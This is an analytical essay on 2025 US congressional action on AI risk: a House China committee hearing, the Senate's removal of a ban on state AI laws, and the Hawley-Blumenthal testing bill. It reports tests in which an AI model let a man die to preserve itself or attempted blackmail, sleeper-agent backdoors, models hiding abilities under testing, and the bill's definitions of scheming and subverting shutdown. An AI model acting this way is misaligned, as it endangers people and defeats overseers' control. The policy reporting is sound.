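The select committee exists to study competition with China, and its hearing had the subtitle *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired it, opened by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI, and called the contest a new Cold War. Three witnesses testified:

- Thomas Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, thought America could lose in two ways. It could slow down out of fear, or it could carelessly let China take its technology.
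- Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, represented the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He was the witness who spoke most directly about superintelligence.
- Clark told the members that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient" because developers also had to get safety right. He expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for stronger controls on chip exports, more federal capacity to test models, and faster use of AI in government.

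Beall argued that the United States was in two races with China. One was the familiar contest for economic, military and political advantage. The other, which he described as "humanity against time", was towards superintelligence. He said Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems.

His recommendations for the first race were deregulation, rapid deployment, and an end to the smuggling of American chips to China. By one estimate, about 100,000 had been smuggled there the year before. For the second, he wanted a classified federal programme to test AI systems for loss of control, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

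Beall was blunter in his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, where he wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be necessary. He used neither phrase aloud. He also wrote, wrongly, that Nobel laureates in physics and computer science "speak in unison of existential risk". There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long rejected the idea that AI poses an existential risk.

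The two-race argument suited this committee because a member who had spent years on export controls could take the warnings seriously without giving up that work. Limits on chip sales would slow China's military AI and also reduce the number of places where anyone could build a superintelligence.

But the same companies would run both races, with the same chips and often the same models, so deregulation to win the commercial race could bring superintelligence sooner. Beall offered a partial answer: America's lead mattered more than its absolute speed, so it could accept some federal rules if it also slowed China down. That might give time for safety work, but it leaves open how much of the lead to use for it.

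### What the members said

Fourteen of the sixteen members present spoke. They differed in what they cited as well as in what worried them:

| Member | Warning or test cited | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (R, Michigan) | None | China, chip smuggling |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D, Illinois) | An insider's remark; a test result | Rogue AI, DeepSeek, chip exports |
| André Carson (D, Indiana) | None | Propaganda and deepfakes |
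| Darin LaHood (R, Illinois) | None | State AI laws and the race with China |
| Neal Dunn (R, Florida) | Test results | Blackmail and hidden behaviour in models |
| Seth Moulton (D, Massachusetts) | None | AI weapons and international rules |
| Dusty Johnson (R, South Dakota) | The witnesses' warnings | Data centres, speed against safety |
| Ritchie Torres (D, New York) | None | Reaching superintelligence before China, energy |
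| Ashley Hinson (R, Iowa) | None | China's copying of American models |
| Shontel Brown (D, Ohio) | None | Jobs |
| Zach Nunn (R, Iowa) | None | China's military AI and its export markets |
| Jill Tokuda (D, Hawaii) | Beall's testimony and "many experts" | Agency budgets, then loss of control |
| Nathaniel Moran (R, Texas) | None | The race, and AI that does AI research |
| Ro Khanna (D, California) | An economist, on jobs | Independent testing, jobs |

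Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, went furthest. He played a film clip of people fighting "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He said it was from *The Matrix*, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that it was not. Krishnamoorthi then displayed a remark about wanting to "build a bunker before we release AGI", which the press had attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist the month before. This was a second-hand anecdote about one insider, much weaker evidence than the signed statements of 2023. Even he soon turned to China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

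He also announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it is safe".

He called this common sense, but it would be very hard to write into a statute. As thezvi objected, nobody has a reliable method for making an AGI share human values. A court would also need to know whose values counted and what evidence would be enough. AI systems are not legal persons, so a bill would have to specify who answers for an AGI that breaks the law. California's SB 1047 had avoided both problems by defining the harm and making the developer responsible for taking reasonable precautions. Krishnamoorthi had not released any text, and in *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, volunteers who supported the idea were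 still inviting suggestions for what the bill should include.

Krishnamoorthi's questions about the Anthropic research were more precise. He described the experiment in which an AI called Alex could save itself by letting a man called Kyle die, and asked Clark whether Alex had done so. Clark said that Anthropic put its models in extreme situations to study them. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him, Clark confirmed that Alex had let Kyle die. Anthropic had published the results only the week before, and the names could have come from nowhere else, so the exchange is unusually clear evidence that a particular piece of research reached a legislator.

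Dunn, who had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter, asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it, whereas nobody would hear about the same behaviour in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's researchers had shown it was possible to build such "sleeper agents", and that checking one outside model for them would take a team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. His doubt was reasonable, since publishing a fault doesn't fix it.

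Tokuda came closest to the researchers' concern. She spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts at federal agencies and on what AI companies owe the public. Then, citing Beall, she called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, and no witness responded aloud.

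Moran cited no expert or test, but he explained that programmers no longer write each rule an AI system follows, and that such systems might soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how America could use this and keep China from doing the same, and which red line China must not cross. Beall answered that the danger begins, in any country, when an AGI can build its own successors. Clark added that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design the next one. Moran agreed about the red line and finished by repeating that America had to win. In July 2026, he and Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

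Khanna asked whether some high-risk AI should have to pass checks by an outside party. Testing with the federal government was voluntary at the time. Clark, Anthropic's witness, thought it was too early to decide and wanted government and industry to agree on the tests first, ideally within a year. Two years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the Senate for a similar requirement that AI systems be tested before release.

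Moulton had been talking about autonomous weapons and civilian casualties, and he wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". He was much less worried about American conduct than about China's. Beall, not Moulton, brought superintelligence into the exchange, as one of three subjects on which he thought the United States needed a clear position.

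Johnson reacted most strongly. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. But he summarised Beall as having said that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had actually said that there could be a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one.

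He then asked whether safety work would slow America down. Clark compared it to seat belts and airbags, which helped to sell cars, and said he saw no trade-off so far. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety "absolutely" could.

Torres treated superintelligence only as a prize. He said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century, and called for urgency like that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He and Tokuda were the only members to use the word "superintelligence".

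### How far Washington was waking up

Transformer reported that members had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. thezvi was less impressed and judged that most of the talk was about beating China.

The transcript mostly supports the less enthusiastic reading. Of the fourteen members who spoke, all but Carson and Khanna brought up China or the AI race. Four members (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) raised the possibility of AI acting outside human control. Wildeford also overlooks Richard Blumenthal's July 2023 Senate hearing, which dealt with human extinction more directly.

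Still, Blumenthal had chosen the subject of that hearing. In June 2025 two Democrats and two Republicans raised loss of control at a hearing on another subject, which suggests that the concern had spread beyond the few legislators who specialised in it. But the committee had invited Beall, so someone there may already have been interested.

The bills lagged behind the speeches. On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Moolenaar had already introduced a bill to track the location of advanced chips. Both bills dealt with China, while the AGI Safety Act had been announced but not yet introduced.

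Transformer also cited recent essays on AI by Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut and the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg, but conceded that its optimism might be "wishful thinking". That week, the Senate was preparing to vote on a budget bill that included the moratorium on state AI laws.

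## The defeat of the ban on state AI laws, May to July 2025

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the idea in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took it up at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans wrote it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill containing most of President Trump's domestic programme. The clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). It exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It would have applied to existing AI laws as well as new ones, and it included no federal rules to replace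 them.

The proposed moratorium came at a bad time for people worried about catastrophic risk. Congress had passed nothing on the subject, and legislators in California and New York were working on bills about the most capable models. The moratorium would have made those bills unenforceable.

The House passed the budget bill in May by one vote, according to the Washington Examiner. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and admitted on 3 June that she had not known the bill contained the AI clause.

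### The case for the moratorium

Supporters argued mainly that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules at once. Sam Altman told Cruz at the May hearing that doing so was "very difficult to imagine". Altman had asked the Senate for federal rules in 2023, but the moratorium did not contain any.

Start-ups had the most sympathetic version of this complaint, because a firm of ten people cannot pay lawyers to track every state legislature as a large company can. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements that Cruz's side published, quotes the American Innovators Network as saying that start-ups faced a patchwork of state rules "on a paper-thin budget". The largest companies wanted the moratorium too. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that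 it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, among others.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, argued that AI products cross state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce (Fortune (2025)). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, thought a pause would give Congress time to write consistent rules based on evidence. Cruz put more weight on China. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the clause would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He also expected Democratic states to use their laws to force left-wing views on chatbots.

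The complaint about compliance costs is the strongest of these, and several opponents of the ban also wanted an eventual federal standard. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told StateScoop in *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* that he might have accepted a moratorium that came with a substantive federal framework. But a ten-year ban would have removed much of the industry's reason to want a federal standard, because companies would already have been free of the state laws they disliked. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post written after the vote, asked why Congress could not wait until a state law caused real trouble and then override it.

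The argument about China is harder to accept, because most state AI bills dealt with privacy, health care, elections, education and employment, and few of those would have slowed the training of a frontier model.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explained that a flat ban on state AI laws would probably have broken the Byrd rule, because it has no obvious effect on the federal budget. Cruz's committee therefore released a different version on 5 June. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that a state that wanted some of this money would have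 to pause its AI laws.

Supporters began to call the measure a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. The new text also set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts. People familiar with the negotiations told Axios (2025) that this money had helped the clause survive, because parts of it now had a small budgetary effect that the Congressional Budget Office could estimate. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the text on the weekend of 21 June.

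The parliamentarian reopened her review within days because senators disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Cruz insisted that it applied only to the new $500 million, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, said that it also applied to the $42.45 billion the BEAD programme already had. On 27 June the parliamentarian allowed the clause on condition that it affected only the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

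Cruz and Cantwell kept arguing over the wording, but they disagreed less than it sounded. Neenan (2025) reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* that the government had already committed the older money to the states, though they still needed approval to spend it. Under Cruz's text, the Commerce Department could take that money back from a state that accepted some of the new funding and then enforced its AI laws. Cruz's office replied that any state could decline the new funding. Cantwell's office answered that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new funding.

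So even on Cruz's reading, a state that took the new money also put its old money at risk. If the fifty states had shared both sums equally, each would have had about $10 million in new money and $850 million in old money.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that Cantwell's reading was probably right and that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also noted that the text forbade participating states to enforce AI laws without making the loss of funds the only penalty. Courts had let private companies sue under similar wording in airline law. An AI company might therefore have been able to sue to block a state's AI law, and the condition would have worked much like the original ban in any state that took the money.

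### The compromise and the night of 30 June

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. The second exemption was meant to cover laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of performers' voices and which Nashville's music industry supports. Blackburn also hoped the deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

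However, the exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against AI voice clones burdens AI systems by design, so a company could argue that the exemption did not cover it. More than 130 organisations made this objection in a joint statement, which Cantwell's staff reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that even the ELVIS Act might not be protected. LawAI had produced a similar analysis on Sunday night, and advocates passed it to Senate leaders on Monday.

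Another campaign began at eight that Monday morning. According to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's *War Room* show. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original ban. The two men and their guests spent hours on air attacking "AI amnesty" for technology companies and telling the audience to contact their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts.

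Bannon also called Blackburn to promise her his audience's support, while Davis urged the White House to keep Trump out of it. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had abandoned the deal. She confirmed it two hours later, and by 9 p.m. she had filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole clause.

The amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium, Blackburn became the third Republican, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth. Cruz had said that Trump considered the compromise "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected a public endorsement at one in the morning, but Trump stayed silent. Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to the log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025), he spoke at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, the vote began five minutes later, and by 4:24 the Senate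 had adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1. The Senate passed the budget bill at noon, 51 to 50. The House approved the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What the opponents said

Blackburn spoke about children and artists throughout. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or deepfakes, "but you know who has passed it? It is our states." In her statement on leaving the deal, she said that states should keep their laws until Congress passed overriding legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

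Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June to defend state authority. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, led the effort. The governors praised the rest of the bill and endorsed American "AI dominance", but objected to losing laws on copyright, sexually explicit AI images and the disclosure of chatbots. Their letter did not mention loss of control. Forty attorneys general from both parties had called an earlier version of the ban "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms associated with AI". The researchers' warnings, by contrast, were about harms nobody had yet seen.

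Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (quoted in Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

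Greene came closest to the researchers' argument. In a post reported by Fox News, she called the clause a violation of states' rights but added that "even the experts warn they have no idea" what AI may be capable of, though she named no expert. She said she would vote against the bill if the clause stayed in. In a speech, she also brought up Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but she was objecting to the government seizing private land "to link the future Skynet", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. She also worried in that speech about factory jobs in her district. After the Senate vote she wrote that "federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now", as quoted in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

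Greene could not vote in the Senate, but the House had passed the bill by one vote, so Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously whatever they thought of her reasons.

Two weeks before the vote, Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quoted Bannon predicting that AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". He evidently took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and this may be why he agreed to give up his airtime. But in Nguyen's account, the arguments he and Davis used in the campaign were about copyright, children, the censorship of conservatives and the power of a few technology executives.

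### Whether the AI safety groups mattered

Several of the groups that fought the moratorium exist largely because of concern about advanced AI. Transformer gave them much of the credit and doubted that Blackburn would have changed her mind without Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others. The best evidence for this is the content of their work. Axios reported that warnings about the $42 billion led the parliamentarian to review again a text she had already cleared. The later objection to the "undue burden" wording concerned the one thing Blackburn had bargained for. She abandoned the deal within a day of that objection, and said on the Tuesday that there were "problems with the language".

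Bannon and Davis were at work during the same hours, so the timing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible. Blackburn's spokeswoman denied that Bannon had persuaded her to back out. These people all had an interest in the answer, since Bannon gains from looking powerful and a senator from looking independent. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, also said that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. His account is slightly stronger evidence because he was giving up credit for his own side, though a group that lobbies Republicans has reason to flatter them.

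The two campaigns probably helped each other. The lawyers gave Blackburn a specific reason to reject the text, and *War Room* assured her that Trump's supporters would not punish her for it. The calls alone seem less likely to explain her decision, because even if all 9,000 contacts had gone to the 53 Republican senators, each office would have received about 170.

The compromise is good evidence that fear of superintelligence had little to do with the result. Blackburn was willing to accept a five-year ban once she believed it spared laws on children and performers. The deal had no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk, and she did not ask for one. Transformer drew the same conclusion, calling the vote more a victory for opponents of the technology companies than for AI safety. It thought a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

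That bet is plausible, though nobody can test it, because the governors, the music industry and the bereaved parents would have had little reason to fight a moratorium that left their own laws alone. The warnings may have helped indirectly, because, as Greene argued, ten years is a long time to forbid new rules for a technology that its own developers expect to change radically. That argument does not depend on any particular forecast. The warnings more clearly influenced the people who wrote the memos and built the coalition. Many of them had come to the subject through concern about catastrophic risk, but they won by talking to senators about broadband grants and country singers.

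### Reading a vote of 99 to 1

The amendment needed only 51 votes, and its passage looked almost certain once Collins had joined it. A Republican who voted against it would have opposed governors and attorneys general from the same party with little chance of saving the clause. Removing the clause also made the budget bill easier to pass before the White House's deadline of 4 July.

The tally is a poor guide to senators' motives, as Cruz's vote shows most clearly. He voted with the majority after leading the fight for the moratorium for weeks and defending it on the floor minutes earlier. The single vote against came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced his retirement that weekend and opposed the whole budget bill. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* explains that he was voting against all amendments on principle. That explanation may be too simple, because earlier in the night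 he had joined every other Republican in a procedural vote to keep a tax amendment alive.

Blackburn's own vote may not have been decisive either. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska became a co-sponsor of the amendment, according to the Congressional Record, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reported that Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also rebelled. With Hawley, Paul and Collins, that would have made five Republicans without her. It is unclear whether all five would have voted the same way if she had kept to her deal, since Republican lobbyists thought on Monday morning that they had the votes to win.

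Hung reads the result as a recognition that AI may need many regulators instead of one. That fairly describes what the governors wanted, but not what Blackburn or Cantwell wanted. Blackburn was willing to override the states once Congress had passed laws she liked, and Cantwell said after the vote that it would allow work on a national framework. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed to the coalition's weakness in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, saying it was easy for its members to agree on what they did not want. Inside Privacy reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. Supporters of preemption tried again before the end of the year.

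## The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025

The moratorium's defeat left states free to regulate AI but created no federal rules. On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, who had opposed the moratorium, and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would forbid companies to release the largest AI models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill defined superintelligence and loss of control, neither of which the two senators had mentioned in their 2023 framework.

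### What the bill defines

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) opens with a statement that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and that the country must therefore set up secure testing. Its rules apply to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. California's SB 1047 used the same number together with a cost threshold.

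The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect, so the threshold would be almost as hard to change as the rest of the law. Gavin Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, applies here too.

The testing programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers:

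- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another enemy of the US government turns the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behaviour
- an attempt at any of these

Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system disobeys its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, changes its own safety constraints without permission, acts beyond the scope people intended, pursues goals they did not intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or behaves in some other unpredictable way that is "harmful to humanity".

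This definition is far broader than what researchers usually mean by loss of control. A chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English seems to fit, because it acted contrary to its instructions, even though the operator could simply switch it off. Such breadth would be a serious fault in a law that punished developers for every incident. It does less harm in S. 2938, where an incident leads only to data collection, but the data could still be misleading. If almost every model shows some loss of control by this standard, Congress will learn very little from the overall rate, and the department will have to report the dangerous kinds separately.

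The bill defines scheming more narrowly, as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding what it can do or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism.

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, it can match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

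The second of these is roughly what researchers call AGI, so the bill sets a lower bar for ability than they do. But a system much cleverer than any person would not count if it could not alter itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a later bill from Sanders and Casar, uses similar wording about matching human performance.

### One developer's path through the bill

A company training a chatbot with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join the programme, which the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up. The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run.

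The secretary could then ask Larkfield for the model's code, its training data, details of its design and training, and its weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

Officials would offer standardised, classified tests. Teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to break the model's safeguards, and the department would arrange independent assessments where feasible. Larkfield would get a formal report on the risks the testers found, and the programme would develop recommendations for containing them.

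If the testers found that the chatbot hides some of its abilities when it suspects a test, Larkfield could still release it. To release a model, a developer must take part in the testing and hand over whatever the secretary requests, but the bill sets no pass mark. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria.

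The government might be able to delay a release anyway. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not define "participate", so a secretary who disliked the results could keep asking Larkfield for more material. Larkfield would then have to comply, or release the model and risk a court finding that it had broken the law.

The fine for that is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A month-long violation would cost Larkfield at least $30 million. The minimum is the same for a giant company as for a start-up that has substantially modified someone else's model, though it would probably bankrupt only the start-up.

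Deployment means giving people outside the company access, which includes publishing a model for anyone to download. Larkfield's own use does not count, so the company could use thousands of copies of the chatbot to work on designing the next model without breaking the ban on deployment. This is a large gap, because many versions of the loss-of-control argument depend on AI systems doing AI research inside the companies that built them.

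The bill also provides no money for the programme and sets no rules for how the department would protect the weights. The senators may have chosen the Energy Department because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and so has long experience with secrets. But a government office holding copies of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### The plan for permanent oversight

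Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, which the department would then update every year. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months to test models and draw conclusions for the first version.

The plan would have to summarise the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves, scheme or automate AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically and continuously, and say whether the government needed a new agency. It would also assess whether the tested systems might escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or pose existential risks.

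In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to require licences for sophisticated general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill instead asked the Department of Energy to gather evidence and then make recommendations on licensing. This made the bill easier to defend against the charge that it regulated on speculation, but it also put off the hardest decisions for at least a year.

One clause directs the programme to develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The department could only present nationalization to Congress as an option, and Congress would need to pass another law before the government could take over a company. Still, the bill, whose lead sponsor is a Republican, would require a federal department to consider public ownership of AI companies.

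The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Where the ideas came from

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had asked for something very similar in June, when he urged the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party to set up "a classified test and evaluation program" to measure loss-of-control and weaponisation risks. S. 2938 would create classified tests and includes both risks in its list of incidents. Beall told members that they needed data to make informed choices for the public, and the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights". He also named AI that builds its own successors as the red line, and the department's plan must cover automated AI development, among other subjects.

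The match shows only that the bill probably shares a source with Beall's testimony, possibly Beall himself. He made the request aloud, and it isn't in the written statement the House published, so a Senate aide who used it must have followed the hearing, read the transcript or talked to somebody who knew his views.

According to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, Beall's group, the AI Policy Network, reported spending $349,000 on federal lobbying by the third quarter of 2025, its first year of lobbying. Testing protocols were among the subjects it lobbied on. This shows that the group was pressing for tests, but not that it drafted the bill, and neither senator credited Beall in their public statements.

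Much of the bill's content also predated Beall's testimony. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. The computing threshold had appeared in President Biden's executive order. Gladstone AI, which Beall co-founded, had used the same two categories, weaponisation and loss of control, in a 2024 report for the State Department. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed testing before release in their own framework.

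Beall's testimony to the committee did not include other parts of the bill. He did not name the Energy Department, ask for compulsory participation or fines, or mention nationalisation. Anthropic's Jack Clark, who also called for federal testing in June, wanted a Commerce Department centre to do it. No witness at that hearing used the word "scheming", a term from research on whether AI models deceive their developers.

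The bill's wording is better evidence of the warnings' influence than its resemblance to Beall's request. Concern about broadband grants, copyright or Chinese chip smuggling would not have produced terms like "scheming behavior" or "loss-of-control scenario". Whoever drafted the bill had read AI safety research or worked with people who had. The wording doesn't show whether the senators would have introduced a weaker testing bill without the warnings, but their record since 2023 suggests that they might have.

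### How the senators presented it

In the bill's announcement, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said that Congress must not let "our national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take a back seat to AI. Blumenthal spoke of unsafe products and of threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither senator's statement mentioned superintelligence, loss of control or human extinction.

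The bill's text, by contrast, emphasises superintelligence more than jobs or civil liberties. Two of the programme's eight listed activities are about superintelligence, and none is specifically about jobs or civil liberties, though those subjects appear in the opening statement, the list of incidents and the requirements for the plan.

The senators did not hide this. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gave loss of control and weaponisation as the main examples of what the programme would study. The senators seem to have used technical language with people who follow AI policy and talked to everyone else about work and freedom.

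This may simply have been what Hawley cared about. He had listed lost jobs among his worries at the first Senate hearing in May 2023, and in November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Blumenthal's choice of words is harder to explain, since he had warned about human extinction in 2023 and told a hearing in 2024 that AGI was close. He may have thought talking about jobs would win more votes.

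The next day, Hawley announced another AI bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer whose system harmed them. Parents can sue the maker of a faulty toy car that hurts their child, and Hawley asked why the law should treat AI differently (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Families of two teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots were already suing the companies, so the sponsors could point to people the bill would help.

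One of the two bills relies on lawsuits after an injury, and the other on tests before release. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful. That works fairly well for a chatbot that harms a child, but badly for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it, where testing before release is more useful. The testing bill is harder to promote, however, because its sponsors have no victims of superintelligence who could speak at a press conference.

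### Supporters and critics

Groups worried about advanced AI welcomed S. 2938. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress has to get serious about oversight if Silicon Valley is right that its AI could "supersede human intelligence". A senator could accept this argument without believing the forecast, provided they treat the companies' stated aims as sincere.

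The most favourable analysis came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Malo Bourgon had attended Schumer's meeting on long-term risk. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own views, called the bill "an exciting step". It praised the requirement that companies disclose almost everything about a model before release, and took the mention of nationalisation as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence.

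It also found two gaps in the bill, which has no requirement to plan for superintelligence built in other countries and does not make companies disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The department could arguably still demand information once a training run starts, because the bill then counts the company as a developer. But the company would not have to announce the run, so officials might not know to ask.

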